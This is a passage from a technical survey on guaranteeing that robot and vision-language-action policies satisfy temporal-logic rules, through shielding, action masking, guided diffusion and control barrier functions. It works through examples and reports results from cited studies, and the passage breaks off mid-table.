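$$A(x) = \{a : f(x,a) \in V\}.$$

The check is recursively feasible if $A(x)$ is non-empty for every state $x$ in $V$. For rules with deadlines or visiting orders, the state has to include the position, the time and the progress so far.

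The same problem arises in model predictive control, in which a controller plans a few steps ahead, executes the first and plans again. A plan can look fine over those steps and still lead into a dead end just beyond them. The standard remedy, which *Formal Synthesis of Control Strategies for Positive Monotone Systems* (2017) applies to temporal logic, is to require every plan to end in a set of states where the controller can keep the system indefinitely. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Time Interval Decomposition* (2022) splits a formula into sub-tasks and requires each one to end in a state from which the later ones are still possible.

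A robot that can stop and turn in place never has this problem with fixed zones, so $V$ can contain every legal position. This is why SafeDec's hard version could satisfy its formulas in every episode with a one-step check. The argument fails if the zone surrounds a walking person, who may approach the robot. It also fails for deadlines, because time keeps passing while the robot turns.

### Shielding

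The classical answer is to work out in advance all the states from which the robot can still keep the rule. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, combine two automata, one that tracks the rule and one that describes roughly how the surroundings can behave. They treat the result as a game in which the environment chooses an observation $l$ and the robot answers with an action $a$. Let $W_0$ be the set of game states in which the rule is unbroken, and let $\delta$ give the next state. Software then repeatedly removes the states in which the environment can force the robot out of the set:

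$$W_{k+1} = \{g \in W_k : \text{for every } l \text{ there is an } a \text{ with } \delta(g,l,a) \in W_k\}.$$

When nothing more drops out, the remaining states form the winning region. The shield permits exactly those actions that lead into it.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a water tank that must never run dry and whose level must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. At 97 litres, a one-step check would allow the valve to open, because the level can reach at most 99 in the next second. But the valve then has to stay open for two more seconds, and the level could reach 103. Three seconds of full inflow add 6 litres, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, the highest whole number that keeps the level below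 100.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield always leaves at least one action. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, removing an action only if the surroundings, as modelled, could then cause a violation whatever the robot did next. Both proofs depend on that model. If the real valve let in 3 litres per second, the tank could overflow even with the shield switched on.

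The game for the water tank has 602 states, and software computed the shield in less than a second. A deadline makes the game much larger, because each state has to include the time. The household robot's game has about 24 million states for a floor of 10 by 10 metres divided into 0.2 m squares, with 60 headings and 161 time steps, and that count leaves out any record of docking. A computer can handle that many, but each further quantity, such as speed or the angle of an arm joint, multiplies the number. The robot also needs a new shield for every house.

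### Simulating a way out

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) avoids the large computation by checking only the state the robot is about to enter. The method needs a backup controller, such as one that brakes the robot to a stop. At each step, the software predicts where the learned policy's action would lead and simulates the backup controller from there. If the simulated robot comes to rest without breaking the rule, the real robot executes the learned action. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

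In the braking example, suppose the robot is 0.55 m from the zone. Another 0.1 s at full speed would take it to 0.45 m, where the simulated braking fails, so it brakes now and stops 5 cm short. If the robot executes a learned action only when the backup controller can recover afterwards, the backup controller will still be able to recover at the next check. Bastani uses this reasoning to prove that the robot stays safe indefinitely if the dynamics are known and deterministic.

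The simulation is easier than solving a game, but more cautious. The winning region contains every state from which some strategy succeeds, whereas Bastani's check accepts only states from which one particular controller succeeds. If a robot could swerve around an obstacle but its backup controller only brakes, the check will make it slow down unnecessarily.

### A second policy that knows only the formula

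Stopping doesn't help a robot that has to reach its charger on time. Yüksel and Aksaray therefore use a backup policy, $\pi_\varphi$, whose only purpose is to satisfy the whole STL formula $\varphi$, including its deadlines and visiting order. Its only inputs are the robot's position, the time, and a record of which parts of the formula are already complete, so it needs no camera images or instruction.

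At each step, the software takes every action $a$ that the robot could choose and simulates what would happen if the robot executed it and then followed $\pi_\varphi$ until the end of the formula's horizon. It joins this simulated future to the path the robot has already driven and computes the robustness of the whole trajectory. The result is a score

$$J(a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \rho > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

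and the allowed set $S$ contains the actions with $J(a) = 1$. This takes one long simulation per action at every time step, which costs far more computing time than SafeDec's single prediction.

Suppose the robot faces its charger from 5.8 m away, a distance of 29 forward moves, and must reach it by step 150. The second policy turns towards the charger if necessary and drives straight to it.

| Action | Moves still needed afterwards | At step 119 (30 moves left afterwards) | At step 120 (29 moves left afterwards) |
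|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 28 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Back | 30 | Allowed | Masked |
| Any turn | 30 (one to turn back) | Allowed | Masked |

At step 119 the robot may still take any action. If it has made no progress by step 120, it can only drive forward from then until it arrives. So it can search for the alarm clock almost until the last moment, but it then has only one spare move for the entire drive. On a real floor, losing two moves to slipping wheels would make it late.

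Visiting orders need no extra machinery. In a second version of the alarm-clock experiment, Yüksel and Aksaray required the robot to check the stove before docking and to stay out of the bathroom instead of the bedroom:

$$\varphi_2 = (\neg\text{Charger})\,U_{[0,150]}\,\text{Stove} \;\wedge\; F_{[0,150]}\,G_{[0,10]}\,\text{Charger} \;\wedge\; G_{[0,160]}\,\neg\text{Bathroom}.$$

The simulated futures now have to include the trip to the kitchen, so the robot has to leave for the kitchen early enough to dock on time. With the same instruction and network weights, the robot drove to the kitchen counter, turned towards the stove, docked, and then found the clock in the bedroom. Under the original rule, it docked first and found the other clock, in the bathroom.

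### The smallest change to the probabilities

Once the software has the allowed set, it needs new action probabilities $\pi$. With $\pi_{\text{FM}}$ for the transformer policy's own distribution (FM stands for "foundation model"), the principle of changing the policy as little as possible becomes

$$\min_\pi\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{FM}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[J(a)] \ge \delta.$$

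Since $J$ is either 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability that $\pi$ assigns to the allowed set. Yüksel and Aksaray set $\delta = 1$, which forces the probability of every action outside that set to zero. Even $\delta = 0.99$ would let the robot enter a dead end with 1 percent probability at each step.

The solution follows in two lines. Let $Z = \sum_{a \in S}\pi_{\text{FM}}(a)$ be the probability that the transformer policy gives to the allowed set. For any $\pi$ that uses only allowed actions,

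$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{FM}}) &= \sum_{a\in S}\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{FM}}(a)}\\
&= \sum_{a\in S}\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{FM}}(a)/Z} \;-\; \log Z.
\end{aligned}
$$

The sum in the last line is itself a KL divergence, between $\pi$ and the rescaled policy $\pi_{\text{FM}}/Z$. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal. The best choice is therefore

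$$\pi^*(a) = \begin{cases}\pi_{\text{FM}}(a)/Z & \text{if } a \in S,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They derive the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. SafeDec's hard version also applies this formula to the probabilities, so the methods differ only in how they decide which actions to allow.

The remaining term, $-\log Z$, is the size of the change. If the transformer policy gives "forward" a probability of only 5 percent at step 120, the robot still drives forward, and the divergence is $-\log 0.05 \approx 3.0$. When the divergence is large, the second policy is effectively steering the robot.

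### The proof and its two assumptions

The guarantee assumes that the robot moves exactly as the motion model predicts and that $\pi_\varphi$ satisfies $\varphi$ from the starting state. The proof also requires $\pi_\varphi$ to be deterministic, which Yüksel and Aksaray ensure by having it always take its highest-scoring action.

By the second assumption, the first action of $\pi_\varphi$ passes the check, so the allowed set is not empty at the start. Any allowed action takes the robot to the next state of a simulated trajectory that satisfies $\varphi$. From there, $\pi_\varphi$ would repeat the rest of that simulation, so its next action passes the next check too. At the horizon, the robot has followed the entire trajectory that passed the last check, so its trajectory satisfies $\varphi$.

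The transformer policy may also end its task early, for example after finding the clock but before docking. The robot then follows $\pi_\varphi$ for the remaining steps. The last check showed that this satisfies the formula, so the guarantee still holds.

The software stops masking once the formula is "already satisfied", which an implementation has to interpret as meaning that no later step can violate the formula. For example, a robot that has visited all its required regions by step 100 may still have to stay out of the forbidden ones until step 180.

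The second assumption is easy to check. Because $\pi_\varphi$ and the motion model are deterministic, a single simulation before the robot sets off shows whether $\pi_\varphi$ satisfies the formula from that starting state. The proof holds even if $\pi_\varphi$ fails from other starting states. Simulation cannot test the first assumption, because it uses the same motion model that is in question.

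### Training the second policy

Yüksel and Aksaray trained $\pi_\varphi$ with two existing reinforcement-learning methods. An STL formula can be evaluated only on a whole trajectory, so a robot that learns by trial and error gets little feedback along the way. Both methods address this problem.

The first method, *TGPO* (Temporal Grounded Policy Optimization; Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025), turns open time windows into a schedule. For the rule "visit A and visit B within 160 steps", it might choose step 35 for A and step 120 for B. The policy then has to reach the goals one after another, with rewards for approaching the current goal, completing it and avoiding forbidden regions. A second network, the critic, estimates how promising each schedule is, and training concentrates on the better ones. In an ablation on a simple point robot, the full method satisfied the formulas in 89 percent of tests,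 compared with 12 percent when the only reward was the final robustness.

Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap (2022), in *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, use a requirement that tightens over time. The reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = \rho(x_t) - \rho_{\max} + \gamma(t), \qquad \gamma(t) = (\gamma_0 - \gamma_\infty)\,e^{-lt} + \gamma_\infty,$$

where $\rho(x_t)$ is the robustness of the current state alone, $\rho_{\max}$ is its largest possible value, and $\gamma$ is the funnel. If the charger is a disc with a radius of 0.25 m, the robustness is 0.25 minus the distance to its centre, and the reward is positive exactly when that distance is less than $\gamma(t)$. With $\gamma_0 = 8$, $\gamma_\infty = 0.05$ and a deadline at step 150, the robot has to be within 2.4 m at step 50, 0.7 m at step 100 and 0.25 m at step 150. The policy needs to know the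 time but not the history. Without the funnel, a simulated wheeled robot failed to learn its task.

Neither method guarantees that the trained policy will satisfy its formula. Meng and colleagues report average success rates of 88 percent for the point robot, 86 percent for a quadcopter and 62 percent for a four-legged robot, so the simulation before the start is worth running. They also train a separate policy for each formula, and each training run took between 5 and 90 minutes. SafeDec lets a user change the rule between runs, but here a new rule may require training a new second policy first.

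### Results in six configurations

The losses of task success reported earlier for SPOC come from an experiment that also tested PoliFormer and FLaRe. Yüksel and Aksaray combined each policy with each of the two second policies in the same simulated house. The robot's task was to find a laptop, and the formula required it to visit three regions in any order and avoid two others. The policies never satisfied the formula without enforcement, because nothing told them about the three regions, but they satisfied it in every run with enforcement. The table shows the task success rate.

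| Policy | No enforcement | Second policy trained with funnel rewards | Second policy trained with TGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

The loss ranges from 1 to 22.5 points. SPOC, which learned only by imitation, loses the most with either second policy. Enforcement takes the robot to places that the demonstrations never covered, where policies trained by imitation tend to do badly. The other two also learned by trial and error and recover better.

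TGPO reduces task success more than the funnel method does with all three policies, although the guarantee is the same. Yüksel and Aksaray suggest that fewer actions have a satisfying continuation under the TGPO policy, so the mask changes the probabilities more. That would fit the check, which rejects any action from which the second policy in use fails, even if another controller would succeed. They do not report how many actions each second policy allowed, which would have tested the explanation.

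The losses might be larger if runs were shorter. A run can last 500 steps, which leaves the policy 320 steps to look for the laptop after the formula expires. The instruction was also the same in every run.

The simulated robot moved as the motion model predicted, the floor plan was known, and the second policy could evidently complete the rule from the start. The theorem implies that every run will succeed under these conditions, so the 100 percent satisfaction rate is expected. The 1,200 successful runs are good evidence that the software implements the algorithm correctly, but they do not test it on a robot that moves differently from its model.

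### Dead ends for the task

The simulations show whether the robot can still satisfy the formula, but not whether it can still find the laptop. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) call an action a "safe dead end" if it passes a local safety check but leaves the policy no chance of completing its task safely. Ideally, the software would multiply each action's probability by the chance that the policy then finishes the task safely. This is the exact conditioning that masking does not achieve, with task completion added to the condition.

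Calculating that chance would require simulating the policy's future camera images, so Nguyen and colleagues use a rough substitute called VICS-G. It intervenes mainly when the policy is about to repeat a move that has just failed or caused a collision. It then ranks up to 13 likely actions by probability, predicted safety margin and recent failed moves. They compared it with a decoder inspired by SafeDec that considers only probability and safety margin. The tests used the safety costs from *SafeVLA* on three tasks, with two policies for each.

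The simpler decoder cut the safety cost by 36 to 88 percent, but it also lowered task success by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points. Its episodes were shorter, so part of its safety probably came from ending the task early. VICS-G cut the safety cost by only 2 to 58 percent but stayed within 2.5 points of the original success rate. When the researchers added a single look-ahead with four simulated futures per candidate action, the share of episodes completed without any safety cost rose from 27.9 to 30.2 percent. That is four more episodes out of 172, which could easily be chance.

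VICS-G gives no hard guarantee, because it can keep the policy's original action even when that action is unsafe. An engineer could still combine such a ranking with Yüksel and Aksaray's method. Their proof holds for any choice within the allowed set, so the software could favour the allowed actions that seem most likely to lead to the laptop, and the guarantee would be just as strong.

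## Correcting continuous trajectories while they are generated

Masking and look-ahead need a list of actions that software can check one by one. VLAs that use diffusion or flow matching don't produce such a list, so software has to correct the numbers in the action chunk, either while the policy refines them or afterwards.

### How a chunk takes shape

A flow-matching policy turns a chunk of noise, $A^0$, into actions by repeatedly following its own predicted direction $v$. With $o$ for the camera images and the instruction, each of the $N$ refinement steps is

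$$A^{\tau + 1/N} = A^{\tau} + \tfrac{1}{N}\,v(A^{\tau}, \tau, o).$$

The chunk is finished when $\tau$ reaches 1. Diffusion policies work similarly but usually need more steps and add a little fresh noise along the way.

Suppose a chunk contains only one number, which is how far to the left of an obstacle's centre the robot passes, in metres. Half the demonstrations passed at +1 and half at −1. The table shows four steps of an ideally trained network, starting from a noise value of 0.20. The last column gives the policy's current estimate of the finished value, $A^{\tau} + (1-\tau)v$, obtained by extending the predicted direction to $\tau = 1$.

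| Step | Value before | Direction | Value after | Estimate of the finished value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 | −0.11 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 3.17 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The robot ends up passing on the left, at 0.97 m, but the early estimates average the two routes. If the obstacle extends 0.5 m to either side, the first three estimates pass through it.

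### Pushing the chunk towards the rule

Gradient guidance adds a correction to each refinement step. Software predicts the states the chunk would produce, computes the formula's robustness on them, and moves the chunk in the direction that increases robustness fastest.

*LTLDoG* (Feng, Luan and colleagues, 2024) applies this correction to LTL formulas, using a diffusion model that generates a whole path through a maze, including the robot's positions. It replaces the minimum and maximum in the robustness calculation with smooth versions, because an ordinary minimum depends on a single moment. A second variant trains a network to predict the robustness of a path that is still noisy. The table shows how often the plan and the executed run satisfied a rule to avoid three blocks. SafeDiffuser, an earlier method, corrects each point of the path during diffusion to keep that point outside the blocks.

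| Planner | Plan satisfies the rule | Executed run satisfies the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| SafeDiffuser | 99.4% | 12.3% |
| LTLDoG, direct gradient | 99.0% | 73.0% |
| LTLDoG, trained network | 98.8% | 92.0% |

SafeDiffuser's plans were discontinuous. A planned path can jump from one side of a block to the other without any of its points lying inside the block, but the robot cannot follow such a path. LTLDoG's plans were easier to follow, though not always. With new formulas about visiting order in the largest maze, the direct gradient satisfied the formula in 67 percent of plans but only 25 percent of executed runs. Some of those formulas could not be satisfied from the robot's starting position.

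Many policies output actions without positions, which leaves a formula nothing to evaluate. Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, fill the gap with a world model, a separate network trained on the same data to predict the next state from the current state and action. Applying it repeatedly gives the predicted states $\hat{s}$. Diffusion steps count down from noisy to clean, so the guided update is

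$$a^{k-1} = \mu(a^{k}, s, k) + \lambda\,\nabla_{a^k}\,\rho_\varphi(\hat{s}) + \sigma^{k}\epsilon,$$

where $\mu$ is the policy's own refinement, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push and $\sigma^k\epsilon$ is the fresh noise. A few more gradient steps follow once the chunk is complete.

The method was tested on a simulated arm that drops a can into a box and must keep the can within 5° of upright. In 50 runs, guidance cut the share that broke the rule from 84 to 4 percent, and every run still completed the task. Generating several chunks and choosing the one with the highest robustness hardly helped, as 82 percent of runs still broke the rule. Only two of the 50 guided runs broke it, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14 percent.

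The formula in this test had to hold at every moment, which suits a method that looks only a short way ahead. A deadline 150 steps away would fall far beyond the chunk. Zoellner and colleagues name long-horizon rules like this as the main direction for further work.

### Why a push is only a preference

The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance relative to the policy's learned distribution. Suppose the policy passes an object at a sideways position $y$ that is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2 m, and the rule requires $y \ge 0.3$ m. The robustness is $\rho(y) = y - 0.3$, so its gradient is 1 everywhere. Ideal guidance then samples from a distribution proportional to $\pi(y)\,e^{\lambda\rho(y)}$, which is the original normal distribution shifted by $0.04\lambda$ metres.

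| Method | Average position | Share of runs that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0 m | 93% |
| $\lambda = 5$ | 0.20 m | 69% |
| $\lambda = 10$ | 0.40 m | 31% |
| $\lambda = 20$ | 0.80 m | 0.6% |
| Draw again until the rule holds | 0.39 m | 0% |

Guidance of any finite strength leaves some violations, as does the bonus in SafeDec's soft version. Strong guidance also pushes the robot much further out than necessary, because it keeps pushing after the rule is satisfied.

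In practice, guidance has a further problem, which *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) traces to the policy's averaged estimate of the finished chunk. Guidance has to evaluate the rule on this estimate because distances mean little in a chunk that is mostly noise. While routes to the left and right of an obstacle are both still possible, the estimate can pass through the obstacle, where the gradient may point towards neither route. In the one-number example, the first estimate is exactly in the middle, where the robustness has no gradient. A cost that rises more sharply at the obstacle's edge makes guidance less reliable, because the estimate is useful only if the cost changes slowly across the routes it averages.

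On a simulated shelf task with obstacles absent from training, guidance completed the task without a collision in 32 percent of runs. Moving the finished chunk to the nearest safe one succeeded in 55 percent. *ConicFlow* (2026) draws the same distinction for generative models in general, noting that soft guidance does not guarantee a feasible result and that methods for hard constraints mostly use some form of projection.

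### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a safety rule into a limit on the next action. It assigns each state $s$ a number $B(s)$, which is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. In discrete time, every action must satisfy

$$B(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,B(s_t), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

The robot may therefore use at most a fraction $\gamma$ of its remaining margin in one step. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and a margin of 10 cm, the next margin must be at least 8 cm. If the condition holds at every step, then $B(s_t) \ge (1-\gamma)^t B(s_0)$, so a robot that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

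The proof needs an action that satisfies the condition in every safe state, and this is the difficult part of designing $B$. Distance works for a robot that can stop instantly. It does not work for the robot in the earlier braking example, which was 0.45 m from a zone and needed 0.5 m to stop. Subtracting the braking distance,

$$B = d - \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

gives −0.05 m there and correctly puts the robot outside the safe set. A good barrier function thus builds the look-ahead into the function itself.

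### AEGIS: correcting the finished action

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies a barrier function to the output of a VLA. Its system, AEGIS, first uses a vision-language model to identify the one object most likely to get in the way. An object detector and depth cameras locate that object, and software encloses it and the gripper in ellipsoids. The barrier function $h$ is the distance between the ellipsoids.

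For each action $u_{\text{VLA}}$ that the policy outputs, AEGIS finds the closest action that satisfies the continuous-time version of the condition:

$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{VLA}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h} \ge -10\,h.$$

If the object stands still, this limits the gripper's approach speed to 20 cm per second at a distance of 2 cm and to 10 cm per second at 1 cm. The filter does not restrict sideways motion, and it leaves the policy's action unchanged when that action is already acceptable.

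By the accompanying theorem, the gripper never hits the object, provided the system picks the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose both that object and the gripper. To test this, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 1,600 episodes across 16 tabletop tasks. They added obstacles to the tasks, either near the target object or across the arm's path.

### Correcting the chunk at every refinement step

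AEGIS looks at one action at a time, so it intervenes only when the gripper is already close. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, use the rest of the chunk to react earlier. Their VLA is π0.5, which generates ten actions in ten refinement steps. After each refinement step, the software does the following:

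1. It adds up the velocities in the current chunk to predict the gripper's next ten positions, $p_j = p_0 + \Delta t\,(a_1 + \dots + a_j)$.
2. It computes the barrier value $B_j$ at each position, which is the distance from the gripper to the obstacle minus a safety margin of 1 cm.
3. If any $B_j$ is below $(1-\gamma)B_{j-1}$, it finds the smallest correction $\delta$ to the velocities that restores the condition along the whole predicted path:

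$$\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad B_j(A+\delta) \ge (1-\gamma)\,B_{j-1}(A+\delta), \quad j = 1,\dots,10.$$

4. It adds $\delta$ to the chunk and passes the result to the next refinement step.

Minimising the sum of squares favours early, small corrections. If the gripper has to be 5 cm further left by the tenth position, ten shifts of 0.5 cm give a sum of 2.5, while a single 5 cm shift at the tenth position gives 25. Since the network receives the corrected chunk, it can adapt the remaining motion to the detour.

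The method enforces only one rule, "always keep clear of the obstacles", written $G\,(\text{distance} \ge 1\text{ cm})$. This is the simplest kind of temporal formula, and the method cannot express a deadline, a visiting order or an "until". The same is true of AEGIS.

The table compares the results on SafeLIBERO. The last two rows cover the long-horizon suite, in which each task has several stages.

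| Measure | π0.5 alone | AEGIS | Correction during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance, all tasks | 18.7% | 77.9% | 82.8% |
| Task success, all tasks | 50.9% | 68.1% | 81.6% |
| Collision avoidance, long tasks | 12.8% | 79.6% | 82.5% |
| Task success, long tasks | 35.8% | 43.8% | 76.8% |

Both methods raise task success as well as safety, because an arm that knocks over a carton often blocks its own way. The methods differ most on long tasks. Hu and colleagues observed that AEGIS can push the arm into unfamiliar positions, such as unusually high above the table, where the policy behaves erratically. English and colleagues argue that such disturbances add up over several stages, and that correcting the chunk during generation limits them.

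The comparison does not cleanly test that explanation. English and colleagues took obstacle positions directly from the simulator, but their figures for AEGIS match those that Hu and colleagues obtained with camera-based detection. Some of AEGIS's collisions happened because it picked the wrong object or underestimated its size. The time limits also seem to differ, and a longer limit gives a policy more chances to finish. Hu and colleagues stopped episodes in the object suite after 300 steps, whereas the runs with correction during generation averaged 306 steps in that suite. On the harder half of the long tasks, those runs averaged 536 steps with a success rate of 72 percent, which would be surprising under the original limit of 550.

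### When to intervene

*SafeFlowMatcher* (Yang, Jang and Han, 2025) argues that correcting the early steps is unnecessary for safety because the robot never executes the intermediate samples. Correcting them can also distort the path or trap parts of it against an obstacle's boundary. Yang, Jang and Han's planner first generates a complete path without corrections, then refines it with barrier corrections, and they prove that the final points lie in the safe set. However, this planner generates positions for a particular planning task, while π0.5 generates actions from images and instructions.

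The objection partly applies to the method of English and colleagues. After the first of ten refinement steps, the chunk is still about 90 percent noise, so the "predicted path" has little to do with where the robot will go. Because the method corrects velocities, its paths cannot jump over an obstacle as SafeDiffuser's did. The correction after the last refinement step is the one that makes the executed chunk safe, at least under the model. English and colleagues do not report a comparison with a version that makes only this last correction, which would show how much the earlier ones contribute.

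Bhattacharya and colleagues work only with finished chunks. Their sampler, CS-Pi, draws a chunk and moves it to the nearest safe one. If this takes a shift of size $\delta$, the sampler mixes the safe chunk with fresh noise and lets the policy refine the mixture into a new chunk. The share of the safe chunk in the mixture is

$$n = \frac{k}{k+\delta},$$

where $k$ is a tuning constant. With $k = 1$, a shift of 0.25 leaves 80 percent of the safe chunk and adds 20 percent noise, while a shift of 1 leaves half. A large shift thus gives the policy a real chance to switch from the left route to the right. The loop ends when the policy itself produces a safe chunk.

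On the shelf task, CS-Pi completed 81 percent of runs without a collision, compared with 55 percent for moving the chunk once. On a real arm, CS-Pi completed 55 percent and the single move 40 percent. The nearest safe chunk avoids the obstacle but may be jerky or miss the object, and returning it to the policy corrects these problems. If the loop reaches its limit without a safe chunk, the software can still execute the nearest safe one.

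### Why collisions remain

English and colleagues' robot collided in 17 percent of episodes, even though it had exact obstacle positions and a condition meant to rule out collisions. They give two main reasons. The barrier function covers only the gripper, so the elbow or forearm can hit something, and the motion model assumes that the gripper immediately moves at the commanded velocity.

Their distance formula probably contributes as well. It measures from the obstacle's centre to the point where a straight line towards the gripper's centre meets the gripper's ellipsoid. The nearest point of the ellipsoid is often elsewhere, so when the obstacle's centre is outside the ellipsoid, the formula often overestimates the distance and never underestimates it. The ellipsoid extends 6, 12 and 11 cm from its centre along its three axes. For an obstacle centre 12 cm away along both of the first two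 axes, the formula gives 9.4 cm, while the true distance is 8.5 cm. The 0.9 cm error is nearly as large as the 1 cm safety margin. On one task in the object suite, the method avoided collisions in only 46 percent of episodes, compared with 78 percent for AEGIS, and English and colleagues suspect the ellipsoid approximation.

The optimisation problem as printed also has no speed limit, so a correction may require a velocity that the arm cannot reach. The real path would then differ from the predicted one.

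Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, compute a barrier function from a three-dimensional map of occupied space and apply it at several hundred points on the arm and any object it holds. Like AEGIS, their filter acts after generation. They reran AEGIS under their own collision criteria and gave it the name of the relevant obstacle, so the figures below are not comparable with those above. The last column gives the share of episodes in which the robot completed the task without a collision.

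| Method | Collision avoidance | Task success | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS, rerun | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA without the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

Including the held object reduced collisions from 23.3 to 8.8 percent of episodes. Even when a gripper clears a bottle, the bowl it is carrying can knock the bottle over. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles the cameras never saw, objects that slipped in the gripper, and quirks of the simulator's contact model.

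Despite the extra protection, the robot did not complete more tasks safely than it did with AEGIS. In some failures, the policy kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching. In others, the arm needed a longer detour than the policy could plan. A filter that makes only small local changes cannot fix these failures, because they require a new plan.

### Barrier functions for deadlines and visiting orders

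Barrier functions can enforce richer STL formulas if they depend on time as well as position. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, measure the time to spare before a deadline. For a single moving target, their function is

$$b = T - \frac{D + v_{\text{target}}\,T}{u_{\max} - d_{\max}},$$

where $T$ is the time left, $D$ the current distance, $v_{\text{target}}$ the target's top speed, $u_{\max}$ the robot's top speed and $d_{\max}$ the largest disturbance. The fraction is the travel time if the target moves away as fast as it can.

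Suppose a robot can move 0.2 m per step, disturbances can reduce that by 0.02 m, and its mobile charger is 4 m away and can move 0.05 m per step. With 50 steps left, the number of steps to spare, $b$, is 13.9. With 30 left and the charger still 4 m away, $b$ is −0.6, so the robot is no longer certain to arrive in time. Keeping $b$ at or above zero makes the robot set off early enough and lets the learned policy act freely until then. For several targets, the software chooses an order, accounts for the travel between them, and enforces the tightest deadline.

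In simulation, the method corrected a policy throughout its reinforcement learning. A rule to visit one of two moving chargers at least every 90 steps held in 99.56 percent of cases. A harder rule, with two timed visits to moving targets and regular charging, held in 95.2 percent. The violations were mostly late arrivals. When the robot's top speed makes the barrier condition impossible to meet, the software relaxes the condition by $\epsilon$. Yüksel and colleagues prove that the delay is then at most $\epsilon/\gamma$ steps, where $\gamma$ here is the rate constant in the barrier condition. But the solver sets $\epsilon$ to whatever value is needed at the time, so the theorem doesn't give a maximum delay in advance.

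The robot in these tests was a point that could immediately move in any direction, and its policy was a small neural network. According to *Logic-VLA*, such filters are hard to use more widely because they work on states such as coordinates, which a VLA does not output, and because it is hard to guarantee that they will always find an allowed action. *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) addresses the range of formulas with spatiotemporal tubes, which are regions of allowed states that change over time.

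An engineer could also adapt Yüksel and Aksaray's look-ahead to a flow-matching VLA by sampling complete chunks. Software would simulate each chunk followed by the backup policy. The robot would then execute a chunk whose whole simulated trajectory satisfies the formula, or follow the backup policy if no chunk passes. Their proof still holds under the same assumptions about the motion model and the starting state, provided the robot executes each chosen chunk in full. However, sampling may not produce an acceptable chunk. If only 5 percent of the policy's chunks pass, 20 independent draws all fail 36 percent of the time, and the backup policy must take over.

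## Fitting the check into the control cycle

A real robot keeps moving while the computer works, so each check has to finish before the next command is due. A controller running at 10 Hz sends a command every 100 ms, and in that time the computer may have to read the sensors, run the policy and check the rule. Much of the work can happen before the robot sets off, including some of the steps that take the most computation.

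### Work before the start and work at every step

In the worst case, the number of states in the Büchi automaton for an LTL formula grows exponentially with the length of the formula, because each state has to record which parts of the formula still have to be satisfied. For the rule "visit all $n$ regions, in any order", the automaton must track which regions the robot has visited, and there are $2^n$ possible sets. Three regions need 8 states, ten need 1,024 and twenty need about a million.

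Reactive synthesis computes a strategy that satisfies a formula whatever the environment does. Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that its worst-case running time for LTL is doubly exponential. The second exponential arises because a Büchi automaton may have several possible next states for the same input, but a strategy must have exactly one, and converting the automaton to that form can increase the number of states exponentially. As a rough illustration, five subformulas could give $2^5 = 32$ states and then $2^{32}$, more than four billion. Shielding avoids most of this growth when the rule is already a deterministic safety automaton. Solving the game then takes time roughly proportional to its number of moves.

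A third approach plans the whole trajectory by mixed-integer programming, in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. These binary variables encode the "or" in a formula. To stay outside a rectangular bedroom whose left wall is at $x = 1$, the robot must be to the left of it, to the right, above or below. Each option gets a binary variable $z$ at every time step, and the first becomes

$$x_t \le 1 + M(1 - z_t),$$

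where $M$ is a large constant. If $z_t = 1$, the robot must be to the left of the wall. If $z_t = 0$, the constraint has no effect. At least one of the four variables must be 1 at each step. The household rule covers 161 time steps, so the bedroom alone needs 644 binary variables. Choosing when to dock adds 151, one for each permitted starting step. In principle, 795 binary variables allow about $10^{239}$ combinations. Solvers rule out nearly all of them without trying them, but no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

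How much of this cost reaches the running robot depends on when the software does the work.

| Method | Before the robot starts | At every decision |
|---|---|---|
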